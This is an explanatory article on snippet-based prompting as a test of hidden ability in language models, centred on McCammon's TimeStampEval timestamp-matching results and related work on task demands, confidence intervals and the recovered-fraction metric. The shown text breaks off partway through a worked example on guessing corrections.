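# Snippet-based prompting as a test of hidden ability in language models

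## What is snippet-based prompting, and why might it reveal a hidden ability?

Snippet-based prompting is a way of testing large language models on tasks that involve long documents. A tester gives the model a short excerpt, or snippet, that should contain what the task needs, then compares its accuracy on the snippet and on the whole document. If the model is more accurate on the snippet, something other than a lack of the tested ability caused some of its failures on the whole document.

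McCammon (2025) gives a clear example in *TimeStampEval*. He needed to cut clips of congressional speeches for an automated podcast, so he asked language models to find when a quotation began and ended in a session of the US House of Representatives. The session lasted a little over four hours, and he gave the models its full transcript, with start and end times in milliseconds for each of the transcript's 2,772 sentences. Each quotation was worded slightly differently from the transcript, for example with "Public Broadcasting Service" instead of "PBS". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, returned exactly the right times in 41.1% of attempts. McCammon then used a text-matching program to pick out the likeliest stretches of the transcript, about twenty sentences on average, and gave the model only those. It was right in 90.0% of attempts at the same quotations.

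The second score is strong evidence that Flash-Lite can recognise a reworded sentence and copy long numbers reasonably well, although the first score alone might have suggested that it was poor at one of these.

The transcript was also short enough for the models to take in whole. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *Lost in the Middle* that developers often trained earlier models with windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens; by 2023 some models had windows of 100,000. McCammon's transcript was about 120,000 tokens long, less than a third of what OpenAI's GPT-5 can hold, and every model in his main experiment received all of it. The average snippet, at 44 tokens a sentence, was under a thousand tokens. But a model does not necessarily handle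 a document well just because it fits in the window. Liu and colleagues compared models with longer-window versions of the same models and found that, when the input fitted both, the two versions used it almost equally well.

Experiments of this kind draw on four conditions. The model and the question stay the same, and only the accompanying text changes.

| Condition | What the model receives with the question | What the score reflects |
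|---|---|---|
| Full-document | The whole document | Locating the relevant part and using it, together |
| Snippet | A short window, whoever or whatever chose it | Mostly using, with little left to search |
| Gold-evidence | Passages marked by people who know the answer | Using the right passage |
| No-evidence | Nothing | Memory and guesswork |

Here, "locating" means identifying which part of the input matters for the question, and "using" means producing the right answer from that part. The gold-evidence condition is a special case of the snippet condition. It is more reliable because a text-matching program can pick the wrong stretch of text. The snippet gain is accuracy in the snippet condition minus accuracy in the full-document condition. For Flash-Lite, it was 48.9 percentage points.

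McCammon did not need the no-evidence condition because nobody can guess a timestamp to the millisecond. The condition matters a great deal for general knowledge questions, which a model may be able to answer from memory. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, questions that people had typed into Google. It answered 56.1% correctly with no document and 88.3% with only the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, so it could have reached well over half of the higher score from memory. When they placed that passage in the middle of twenty or thirty others, accuracy could fall below the 56.1% the model scored with no document.

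### Performance and capability

The idea that someone can have an ability and still fail a test of it is much older than language models. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker says or understands on a given occasion. Native speakers struggle to follow a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar.

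In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines. Two of his examples from psychology show what a tester can learn by removing an obstacle. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Yet when psychologists showed babies a puppet show, which didn't require them to control their hands, the babies stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. They had expected things to fall, but their poor motor control had hidden it. In the other example, chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because of the shape of their throats. To avoid that obstacle, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

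Giving a language model a snippet removes the demand of searching a long text, much as the puppet show removed a demand on the babies. The tester can then see whether the model still fails. If it does, as Nim did, there is stronger evidence that the ability is missing.

Saying that a model "knows" something is contentious, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid the word in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. People who test AI systems more often speak of capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) connects the terms by defining competence as having a capability and performance as successfully manifesting it. Nobody has a list of the ideal conditions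 for a language model, and a short input is at best closer to ideal in one respect.

The distinction applies to both success and failure, since a student who cheats can pass without the knowledge and a very nervous one can fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf criticize researchers who study language models for overlooking the second possibility. They use the term auxiliary oversight for the assumption that failure on a test of some ability always means that the ability is missing. *Representation in large language models* (2025), which draws on work by Harding and Sharadin, argues more broadly that evaluators often take good scores as proof of competence and bad scores as proof of its absence.

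### When is searching a separate demand?

The term "task demands" comes from psychologists who study children. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) informally defines a task demand as a feature of a task that poses challenges unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank tested models on the same material in a more and a less demanding form. In one comparison, they gave the model a passage without its last word. The more demanding form explicitly asked which word was most likely to come next, while the less demanding form only measured the probability the model assigned to the right word. In another, they either had the model write out the answer to a trick question about prices or compared the probabilities it assigned to the correct answer and the tempting wrong one. Across four domains, from grammar to reasoning by analogy,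 models scored lower on the more demanding forms, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. Flash-Lite's large gain fits that pattern, though models that already score above 90% have little room to improve.

Hu and Frank describe a test with fewer demands as purer, and not necessarily just easier. In an arithmetic test, for example, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the sums into word problems changes the test's other demands but not the arithmetic.

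Whether searching a transcript is more like the larger numbers or the word problems depends on what the tester wants to know. Millière and Rathkopf give two conditions for an auxiliary demand: it has to lower performance, and it has to be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. If a model does better with a snippet, that is evidence that searching meets the first condition, but not that it meets the second. If the ability being tested is recognising a reworded sentence and copying out its two timestamps, searching is a separate demand and the snippet gives the purer test. If the ability is finding a quotation in four hours of speech, as McCammon's podcast required, searching is most of the task, and supplying the snippet does much of it for the model.

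This second judgment can be hard to settle, as in a dispute that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Webb and colleagues had found that language models could match or beat the average person at letter puzzles, where the solver applies a change made in one string of letters to another string. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the scores drop, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting letter positions, which models do unreliably without a programming tool, so the drop might be a failure of counting. Millière and Rathkopf find the reply plausible. They add that people also have to count, but may find it easier, especially when they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

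### Why evaluators care

Elicitation means changing the prompts, tools or training around a model so that a test shows more of what it can do. Shortening the document is one simple form. Another is letting the model reason at greater length. Millière and Rathkopf describe cases in which a model fails a problem but solves it when it can first write out a longer chain of reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists context length, prompt format and limits on the output among the factors that can affect a model's score.

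The full-document score may be all that matters to a company that wants a model to search transcripts unaided, but an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities also needs to know what the model can do with help. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* says the purposes of evaluation include estimating risks, assuring that a system is safe, and predicting whether future models could lead to catastrophic harm. For those purposes, missing an ability makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model fails to find a security flaw in a program of a hundred thousand lines, and the evaluator records that it cannot recognise flaws of that kind. Someone who later gives it the same program one file at a time may discover that it can. Providing such help doesn't take much expertise. In McCammon's experiment, an off-the-shelf text-matching library was enough to more than double Flash-Lite's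 accuracy.

### An older design under a new name

"Snippet-based prompting" is not an established term. McCammon uses it in passing, in the caption to a results table, and calls his working method "Assisted Fuzzy". The table reports a control experiment that used short windows around selected passages. He already knew the position of each passage, and each appears word for word in the transcript. Researchers on question answering would call this an "oracle" setting, their usual name for the gold-evidence condition.

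Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) ran an early comparison of this sort in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*. They examined fifty questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 92% of the answerable ones. They then compared a question-answering system given the full text with a version given only the "oracle sentence", the one containing the answer. With only the oracle sentence, the system's F1 score, which measures the word overlap between its answer and the right one, rose from 79.9 to 84.3 on SQuAD, where the text averages five sentences. It rose from 63.8 to 75.5 on NewsQA, a collection of questions about news articles that average twenty sentences. However, Min and colleagues trained a separate model for each condition, so their figures do not show what one fixed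 model does with two different inputs. The model trained on oracle sentences also missed 14% of the NewsQA questions that the full-text model had answered correctly.

Once models could follow instructions in plain text, researchers no longer had to retrain them for each condition. Liu and colleagues ran their "closed-book" (no-evidence) and "oracle" settings on the same models. *Attention Instruction* (2024) reports the same two settings for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, which scored 39.92% with the question alone and 91.71% with the "gold document". Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A MapReduce Approach to Effectively Utilize Long Context Information*, treat the two settings as lower and upper bounds on what a model can achieve with documents found by a search engine. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*,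 compares four conditions using the same prompts and scoring rules: no evidence, the full document, gold evidence, and passages picked by a search program. He does not accept the gold-evidence score as an upper bound, because the marked passages may leave out a neighbouring sentence that would have helped.

Zhang and colleagues were working on retrieval-augmented generation, which looks much like snippet-based prompting. A search component fetches documents or fragments that seem relevant to a user's question, and the language model uses them to write its answer. The aim is a better answer, so whoever runs the system doesn't need to know how the model would have done with the whole collection. Often they couldn't find out, because the collection wouldn't fit in any context window. But a tester who narrows the input to diagnose failures needs to score the model on the same questions with both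 the full and the narrowed input.

The tester also has to treat a bad search differently. When the search component misses the right passage, a retrieval system has failed its user. The tester can't tell from that case whether the model could have used the passage, because the model never received it. Xia therefore measures how much of the needed evidence a search returns separately from what the model does with that evidence. McCammon's experiment belongs to both traditions. He ran the text-matching program before the model to get his podcast clips accurately and cheaply, but he also recorded how the models did without it, so his scores can be used to diagnose the models.

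## What happened when models got twenty sentences instead of a whole transcript?

The quotations for McCammon's podcast come from the Congressional Record, the lightly edited official account of what members of Congress say. The audio comes from videos of the same sessions, which a speech-to-text service transcribes with timestamps. This transcript often differs from the Record. The service may write "Rule 20" instead of "Rule XX", or end a sentence after "Mr." because of the full stop. Searching for exact matches would miss many quotations, so McCammon used language models instead.

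In McCammon's test, an answer counts only if the start and end times are both exactly right. An answer that starts one sentence late fails, even if an editor might accept the clip. The main experiment covered three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), each group listed from largest to smallest. All six could reason before answering. McCammon used the prompt layout that had worked best in his earlier trials, so the full-document scores aren't the result of a careless prompt.

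He drew sixty passages from the House session of 11 June 2025: twelve each of one, two, three, five and ten consecutive sentences, spread evenly over the transcript. Each model tried each passage three times, starting afresh each time, for 180 attempts. He used the passages first verbatim and then altered. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the alterations, following six examples, by changing punctuation, expanding or shortening abbreviations, swapping in synonyms and adding or removing filler words. On average, the altered text was 91% similar to the original, measured by the number of character edits needed to turn one into the other.

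### From 2,772 sentences to about twenty

The program that narrows the transcript uses RapidFuzz, a Python library that scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 100. The library's basic score is twice the number of characters the texts share in the same order, as a percentage of their combined length. In the documentation's example, "this is a test" and "this is a test!" share 14 characters and have 29 in total, so the score is 28/29, or 96.55.

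McCammon's program begins by cleaning the quotation. It strips out forms of address such as "Mr. Speaker" and evens out differences in punctuation.

It then searches the transcript in two ways. One search compares the quotation with each sentence and keeps up to three sentences that score above 70. This suits single-sentence quotations, but it will usually miss a quotation made of two equally long sentences, which can score no more than 67 against either one. The other search joins all the sentences into one string and looks for the stretch that best fits the quotation, regardless of sentence breaks. For quotations of up to 64 characters, RapidFuzz guarantees the best fit. For longer ones, it saves time by trying only the positions suggested by long runs of shared characters, so it may return a slightly worse fit. McCammon found by trial and error that neither search was enough on its own.

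Next the program adds sentences on both sides of each match. If it estimates that the quotation has *m* sentences, the number it adds on each side is

*m* + min(8, max(3, ⌊*m*/4⌋)).

The last part is a quarter of *m*, rounded down, but at least three and at most eight. For a one-sentence quotation, a quarter rounds down to zero, so the minimum applies and the program adds 1 + 3 = 4 sentences on each side. For ten sentences, a quarter rounds down to two, so the minimum applies again and the program adds 10 + 3 = 13. The formula includes the quotation's length because a search may match only one end of it. If the match is the last of ten sentences, the first is nine sentences back, which is within the margin of thirteen.

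Finally, the program merges any windows that overlap and restores the timestamps. The model receives the remaining windows, at most four, and picks the start and end times.

When a match covers the whole quotation, these rules produce a window of 9 sentences for a one-sentence quotation and 36 for a ten-sentence one. (McCammon describes the windows as typically 3 to 18 sentences long, which does not fit his formula.) One window per quotation would average about 19 sentences across the five lengths he tested. He reports an average total of about 20, so the program probably sent only one window in most cases. If so, the model seldom had to choose between similar sentences from different parts of the session.

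### Verbatim quotations

McCammon ran his gold-evidence control before trying the whole procedure. The control used verbatim quotations with a window cut around each one, so neither rewording nor a failed search could cause an error.

Flash-Lite, the weakest model, gained the most. With the full transcript, it had found 38.9% of single sentences, 69.4% of two-sentence passages and 22.2% of ten-sentence passages. With twenty-sentence windows, it scored 100% at every length. So did Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which had mostly scored above 80% with the full transcript.

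GPT-5 nano was the exception. It was right every time on passages of up to three sentences, but scored 88.9% at five sentences and 77.8% at ten. On the full transcript it had scored 77.8% and 52.8% at those lengths. The difficulty of searching a four-hour session cannot explain the remaining failures, because the prompt contained the passage word for word and nano still returned at least one wrong time.

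### Altered quotations

With altered quotations, McCammon used the full procedure, including the automatic search. All six models improved.

| Model | Full transcript | Snippets | Snippet gain (points) | Cost per correct answer, full transcript | Cost per correct answer, snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 100.0% | 8.9 | 9.87¢ | 1.27¢ |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.2% | 97.8% | 15.6 | 2.56¢ | 0.24¢ |
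| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.1% | 90.0% | 48.9 | 1.54¢ | 0.06¢ |
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 100.0% | 4.4 | 12.44¢ | 0.93¢ |
| GPT-5 mini | 84.4% | 97.8% | 13.4 | 2.40¢ | 0.11¢ |
| GPT-5 nano | 72.2% | 93.3% | 21.1 | 0.62¢ | 0.05¢ |

McCammon does not report how often the search program found the right passage, but the results in the table show that it must have found every quotation. A model cannot guess the times, so it can succeed only if the snippet contains the right sentences, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on every attempt. The errors that Flash-Lite and nano still made therefore came from the models rather than the search program.

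He also gives no score for the search program working alone, although its best match already corresponds to particular sentences, and so to particular times. Without that score, nobody can say how much the language model added to the finished procedure, but the comparison between full transcript and snippet doesn't depend on the missing score.

With snippets, the models received about 99% less text and used an average of 810 reasoning tokens, down from 1,230. The average response time fell from 16.1 to 8.1 seconds, and Flash-Lite's fell from 20.1 to 3.1. Across the six models, the cost of a correct answer dropped from about 5.5 cents to less than half a cent. GPT-5 mini with snippets was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 with the full transcript, at less than a hundredth of the cost per correct answer.

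### Four models that scored zero

McCammon had earlier run a small pilot on twelve models, most of them older. It used six altered quotations, which he wrote by hand, and three attempts at each. With the full transcript, four of the models failed all eighteen attempts. With snippets their scores were far apart:

| Model | Full transcript | Snippets |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 0% | 88.9% |
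| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0% | 61.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | 0% | 16.7% |

The full-transcript scores alone would have given an evaluator no reason to prefer any of the four models. But o3-mini could match a reworded quotation to its timestamps about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 83.3% with the same help, while GPT-4.1 nano mostly could not. One possible reason is that o3-mini reasons before it answers and GPT-4.1 nano does not.

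Six quotations is a very small sample, but the gap between o3-mini and GPT-4.1 nano is too large for one or two unusual quotations to explain. Since o3-mini failed only two of its eighteen attempts, it must have got every quotation right at least once, so the snippets must have contained all six. GPT-4.1 nano succeeded three times, so it got at most three of the six right.

The size of the pilot's gains is less certain because McCammon describes the pilot's prompts in two ways. In one place they have a harder layout, with the question after the transcript, and in another they have the better layout of the main experiment. If the full-transcript attempts used the harder layout and the snippet attempts used the better one, some of the improvement came from the layout.

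### How much can nine attempts show?

The control with verbatim quotations was small. McCammon tested each model on fifteen passages, three of each length, with three attempts at each passage, so every percentage comes from nine attempts. Flash-Lite's 100% at ten sentences means nine out of nine, and nano's 77.8% means seven out of nine.

The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work here because it multiplies the success rate by the failure rate, which gives a perfect score a margin of zero however few the attempts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using the formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), for small tests. They recommend the Wilson interval, among other alternatives. For a perfect score on *N* attempts, its lower end at 95% confidence is *N*/(*N* + 3.84), so nine attempts give a range of 70% to 100%.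 The more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval has a lower end of 66%.

Both ranges assume that the nine attempts were independent, but they were not. Some passages are harder than others, and a model that fails on one is likely to fail on it again. For example, on the full transcript GPT-5 missed four of its 36 attempts at single sentences, and three of those misses were on the same sentence, a member's request to address the House for one minute. When McCammon gave it the transcript in a different format, it got that sentence right all three times.

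Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore advises testers to average the attempts at each question and calculate the margin of error from those averages. If a model's attempts at a question always agree, they count as one observation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, gives a standard formula for the cases in between. Agreement multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of attempts per question and ρ measures how closely they agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). With three attempts at each of three questions and ρ at 0.5, the factor is 2, so the nine attempts count as four and a half independent ones. With ρ at 1, they count as three, and the Wilson interval for three out of three runs from 44% to 100%.

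Under the same worst-case assumption, Flash-Lite's full-transcript score of 22.2% at ten sentences, which comes from twelve passages, has an interval of about 7% to 51%. This slightly overlaps the interval for its perfect snippet score, so the jump from 22.2% to 100%, the most striking result in the control, is not secure by itself. Flash-Lite's results across all five lengths are much firmer. It was right on all fifteen passages with short windows (interval 80% to 100%) and averaged 44.4% on sixty passages with the full transcript (interval 33% to 57%).

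GPT-5 nano's result is weaker evidence. The model succeeded in seven of nine attempts at ten sentences, which gives a range of 45% to 94% even if the attempts were independent. Its full-transcript score of 52.8% is inside that range, so the control cannot establish that a short window helped nano with long passages. It also cannot establish that nano was worse at them than Flash-Lite.

### Two sets of baselines

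The results for altered quotations come from more attempts, but McCammon reports two different sets of full-transcript scores for them. The table comparing full transcripts with snippets lists 41.1% for Flash-Lite, 82.2% for Flash and 95.6% for GPT-5. An earlier table, for what should be the same condition, lists 46.1%, 87.8% and 92.8%. With the earlier scores, Flash-Lite's gain from snippets would be 43.9 points instead of 48.9, and GPT-5's would be 7.2 instead of 4.4.

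The number of attempts may explain the difference. McCammon reports 180 attempts per model in each condition, but every score in the snippet comparison is a multiple of 1/90. Flash-Lite's 41.1%, for example, is 37/90, and its 90.0% is 81/90. With 180 attempts, about half of the scores should have been odd multiples of 1/180, as several in the earlier table are. His outline of the experiment also lists six passages per length, not the twelve given in the text. Six passages at each of five lengths, with three attempts per passage, make 90 attempts. The snippet comparison probably comes from a separate run with 30 passages.

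Thirty quotations are still enough to show that Flash-Lite improved. Even if each quotation counts only once, Flash-Lite's confidence intervals are roughly 26% to 59% with the full transcript and 74% to 97% with snippets. GPT-5's gain of 4.4 points is only four attempts out of ninety, and two difficult quotations could account for all of it.

All the snippet results in the main experiment come from one day in the House. McCammon also tested Flash on ten sessions from both chambers between 1989 and 2025, with a single attempt at each of 1,800 verbatim passages. It found 97.1% of them, so its high score on the main transcript was not unique to that day. But he gave it only the full transcripts, so nobody knows how much the snippet gain would vary between sessions. The alterations were also mild and artificial, and McCammon accepts that real transcription errors can be worse. A quotation that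 differs more from the transcript would be harder for the model, and the search program would be more likely to miss it.

### Was length the difficulty?

McCammon concludes that input length is the decisive factor. In his view, the models have little trouble matching a quotation to its timestamps but have difficulty "maintaining coherence across extended transcripts".

The experiment supports him on the matching. Flash-Lite scored 90% with snippets, so a lack of that skill cannot explain why it failed in more than half of its attempts at the full transcript. Most of those failures were not near misses, either. With verbatim quotations and the full transcript, the three Gemini models were off by exactly one sentence in an average of 1.7% of attempts. Even if Flash-Lite made all of those errors, they would account for only about 5% of its attempts, and it failed in 55.6%.

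The design does not fully support the other half of his conclusion. Cutting 2,772 sentences to about twenty shortens the input, but it also removes nearly all the sentences that the model could mistake for the right one. Either change could have raised the scores.

Some of McCammon's own results suggest that a sentence is harder to find when the transcript contains similar ones. The sentence that GPT-5 missed three times closely resembles the standard wording House members use whenever they ask to make a one-minute speech. On the full transcript, the six models together found 75.9% of single sentences and 93.1% of two-sentence passages, and McCammon suggests that single sentences are easier to confuse with others. He also asked the models how much grant funding to combat the opioid crisis a speaker had mentioned. The correct answer, $8.6 billion, appears once in the transcript. Every model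 that answered wrongly gave $9.4 billion, which appears eight times.

To vary the length directly, he also joined three sessions into one text, cut it to lengths from 100,000 to 900,000 tokens, and tested Flash on each without letting it reason. Its accuracy on verbatim quotations stayed above 95% up to 400,000 tokens, then fell to 87% at 500,000 and 84% at 900,000. On altered quotations it was about 85% up to 400,000 tokens and 69% at 900,000. But a longer text also contains more sentences that resemble the quotation, so the decline here could again come from either the length or the similar sentences. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to shorten the text while keeping the similar sentences, or keep it long and tell the model where to look.

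## How do you calculate what a snippet gain means?

The snippet gain alone can mislead because it depends on how much room a model had to improve. With altered quotations, GPT-5 gained 4.4 points in McCammon's experiment and Flash-Lite gained 48.9. But GPT-5 had already scored 95.6% with the full transcript, so 4.4 points was the most it could gain. It is fairer to divide the gain by the failures that were there to remove:

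share of failures removed = (snippet score − full score) / (1 − full score)

Flash-Lite failed in 58.9% of its attempts at the full transcript, so the snippets removed 48.9/58.9, or 83%, of its failures. They removed 100% of the failures for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 76% and 88% for the other three models. Although the gains differ by a factor of eleven, the snippets removed most of the failures for every model.

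The share also depends less on which of McCammon's two baselines is right. If Flash-Lite scored 46.1% with the full transcript instead of 41.1%, its gain would drop by five points, but its share would drop only from 83% to 81%. But the share is unreliable when a model has few failures, as GPT-5 did.

### How often did the model find the passage?

The share of failures removed doesn't say what caused them. To estimate how often a language model failed at locating, a tester needs some account of how it reaches an answer. The simplest is a two-step model, in which the language model has to locate the passage and then use it:

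full score = P(locate) × P(use once located)

The snippet gives the model the relevant passage, so the snippet score is an estimate of how often the model answers correctly once it has found the passage. Dividing the full score by the snippet score then gives an estimate of how often it finds the passage. For Flash-Lite this is 41.1/90.0, so it found the passage in about 46% of its attempts.

By this estimate, Flash-Lite failed to locate the passage in 54.3% of attempts, and in another 4.6% it located the passage but returned the wrong times. Failure to locate the passage therefore accounts for 92% of its errors. The snippets removed only 83% of the errors because Flash-Lite would still have got a tenth of the missed passages wrong after being shown where they were.

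Some evidence suggests that the two steps can fail separately. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test on online discussions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.7% when given only the relevant comments, 81.4% when given correct labels for how the question's criterion applied to each comment, and 98.6% when given both.

The estimate of 46% assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that the passages Flash-Lite located were neither easier nor harder to use than the others. They may well have been easier, since heavy rewording makes a quotation harder both to find and to match. If Flash-Lite correctly used every passage it located, it located 41%. If instead it located all of the 10% that it got wrong even with snippets, it located 51%. The true figure must be between these two, so the assumption of independence doesn't change the estimate much.

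It matters much more when the snippet score is low. In McCammon's pilot, o3-mini and GPT-4.1 nano both scored zero with the full transcript, so the two-step model implies that neither ever located a quotation. But by the same reasoning about extremes, o3-mini, which scored 88.9% with snippets, could have located up to 11% of the quotations. GPT-4.1 nano, which scored 16.7%, could have located up to 83% and then failed to return the right times.

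Both the estimate and the ranges also assume no length penalty. Suppose Flash-Lite could use 90% of passages in a snippet but only 60% in a four-hour transcript, even after locating them. Then it must have located 41.1/60, or about 69%, of them. The two scores are consistent with both this figure and the 46% estimate, and other experiments provide evidence that length penalties exist.

The last assumption is that the snippet always contains the target. This held in McCammon's main experiment, but it often fails when a program chooses the snippet. If his program had missed one quotation in ten, Flash-Lite's 90% would have meant that it used the quotation every time the snippet contained it.

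Some researchers try to observe the two steps directly. In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 systems on questions about facts that users had mentioned in earlier conversations. For a sample of questions, they checked whether a simple search program could find the conversation containing the needed fact. When a system had answered wrongly, the program found the evidence about ten times as often as it missed it. They concluded that the systems' main weakness was using evidence, not retrieving it.

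The two calculations define a failure of use differently, which may be why this result seems to be the opposite of the one for Flash-Lite. *MemTrace* counts a failure as one of use if its search program could reach the evidence, whether or not the tested system had noticed it. If a language model receives a whole history and overlooks the relevant conversation, that is a failure of use in *MemTrace* but a failure of locating in the two-step model.

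### Allowing for what the model already knows

The two-step model also implies that a language model always fails if it doesn't locate the passage. This is reasonable for timestamps but not for general knowledge, where the language model may remember the answer. If it falls back on memory whenever it misses the passage, the full score becomes a mixture:

*S*_full = *L* × *S*_oracle + (1 − *L*) × *S*_no

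Here *L* is the probability of locating the passage, *S*_oracle is the gold-evidence score and *S*_no is the no-evidence score. Solving for *L* gives (*S*_full − *S*_no) / (*S*_oracle − *S*_no).

Xia uses the same ratio for a more general purpose. He writes it as

recovered fraction = (*S*_c − *S*_no) / (*S*_oracle − *S*_no)

where *S*_c is the score in whichever condition the tester wants to assess, such as the full document or passages from a search program. The denominator is what the gold evidence adds to the model's score, and the numerator is what the tested condition adds. Xia doesn't treat the ratio as the probability of locating, since a model can also lose part of the benefit by combining passages badly or giving its answer in the wrong form.

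One of his examples is Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Its F1 score was 0.241 with no evidence, 0.733 with the full document and 0.767 with gold evidence. The full document added 0.492 and the gold evidence added 0.526, so the recovered fraction was 94%. (Xia reports 91% because he sorts the questions into groups, calculates a fraction for each group and averages them.)

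Leaving out the no-evidence score would have made little difference there, since 0.733/0.767 is 96%. It makes a large difference for Google's Gemma3-12B on a similar collection, 2WikiMultiHopQA. The model scored 0.314 with no evidence, 0.537 with full documents and 0.783 with gold evidence. Its full-document score is 69% of its gold-evidence score, but the recovered fraction is only 48%, because much of the full-document score could have come from memory.

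The ratio is meaningful only if *S*_oracle is greater than *S*_no, because otherwise the gold evidence gave no benefit to recover. For Qwen2.5-14B, this ruled out 9 of the 38 groups of HotpotQA questions, or 13 of the 200 questions. All 13 were comparison questions, and the model scored 0.698 on them both with gold evidence and with none. The recovered fraction therefore describes only the questions where evidence helped, and Xia reports the ordinary scores for all questions beside it.

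The fraction can also be below 0 or above 1. It is negative if the document makes the model do worse than it does from memory, as happened to GPT-3.5-Turbo when Liu and colleagues put the answer in the middle of many other passages. It exceeds 1 if the tested condition beats the gold evidence, which can happen because gold evidence can leave out helpful context. In one of Xia's tests, passages from a search program gave Qwen2.5-14B a fraction of 1.079. In his main tables, Xia replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, but he also publishes the original values.

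### What Xia found

Xia tested five open models with between 8 and 24 billion parameters on 200 questions about synthetic texts, 200 from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each model answered all 900 questions in each of the four conditions, giving 18,000 answers. The synthetic texts were about 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens long. For the snippet condition, a keyword search program picked the three best-matching fragments of the document.

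The snippets had opposite effects on the synthetic texts and HotpotQA. These are the F1 scores for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Questions | No evidence | Full document | Snippets from search | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.975 | 0.903 |
| HotpotQA | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 |

On HotpotQA, the snippets made the model worse, so the share of failures removed is negative (−54%). Dividing the full score by the snippet score gives a locating probability of 124%, which is impossible, so at least one assumption of the two-step model must be false. The assumption most likely to be false is that the snippet contains the target, since Xia found that the search program had returned all the necessary passages for only 54% of the HotpotQA questions.

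Xia also had each model cite the passages it relied on, and a program classified the failures by comparing those citations with the gold evidence. A wrong answer counted as a locating failure if its citations had almost no overlap with the gold evidence. On the synthetic texts, Qwen2.5-14B had locating failures on 36.0% of all questions with the full document and on none with snippets. On HotpotQA, the three models in his main comparison had locating failures on only 0.5% to 1.5% of questions with the full document, so there were few for snippets to fix. With snippets, the rate rose to between 22.5% and 26.0%.

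These labels are rough. Xia and a second annotator sorted 300 of the failures by hand, and the program's label matched their final label for only 154. The totals for locating were closer, since the program assigned 74 failures to that category and the annotators assigned 81. That makes the large drop from 36.0% to zero more credible than any individual label, but it doesn't validate the small percentages on HotpotQA.

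A more serious doubt concerns the synthetic texts. In a larger set of 3,200 of them, Qwen2.5-14B's recovered fraction with the full document was 0.999 at 4,000 tokens, 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, the model recovered almost nothing if the evidence was in the first eight tenths of the text, and everything if it was in the last tenth. Multiplying the length by the fraction gives about 5,000 tokens at each length from 8,000 upwards. The result is roughly the same for the other two models in the main comparison, which come from two different families.

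One would expect this if the models had received only about the last 5,000 tokens of each text. Xia set the context window to 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented that, and a model can favour the end of a text even when it receives the whole text. But if the software did shorten the texts, then in many of the "locating failures" the evidence never reached the model. Anyone repeating the experiment should record how many tokens the model processed.

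### Lucky guesses

A snippet leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from, so a guess is more likely to be right. A quotation of ten consecutive sentences can start in 11 places in a twenty-sentence window, but in 2,763 places in McCammon's full transcript. If the quotation's length is known, a random guess will be right 9.1% of the time with the window and 0.04% of the time with the transcript.

There is a standard correction for this. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, with probability *g* of being right. Its score is then *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which gives

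*k* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

This is the recovered fraction again, with the guessing rate as the no-evidence score and a perfect gold-evidence score.

The correction matters little for timestamps. In the control with verbatim quotations, GPT-5 nano scored 77.8% on ten-sentence passages in short windows, and the correction lowers this to 75.6%. Its full-transcript score of 52.8% hardly changes, so its gain falls from 25.0 points to 22.8. The correction assumes that the model guesses blindly and is right one time in eleven, but McCammon cut the control windows around the centre of each passage, so a model that always picked the middle would be right more often than that.

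For yes-or-no questions *g* is 50%, and the correction matters much more. Suppose a model scores 60% with the full document and 80% with the snippet:

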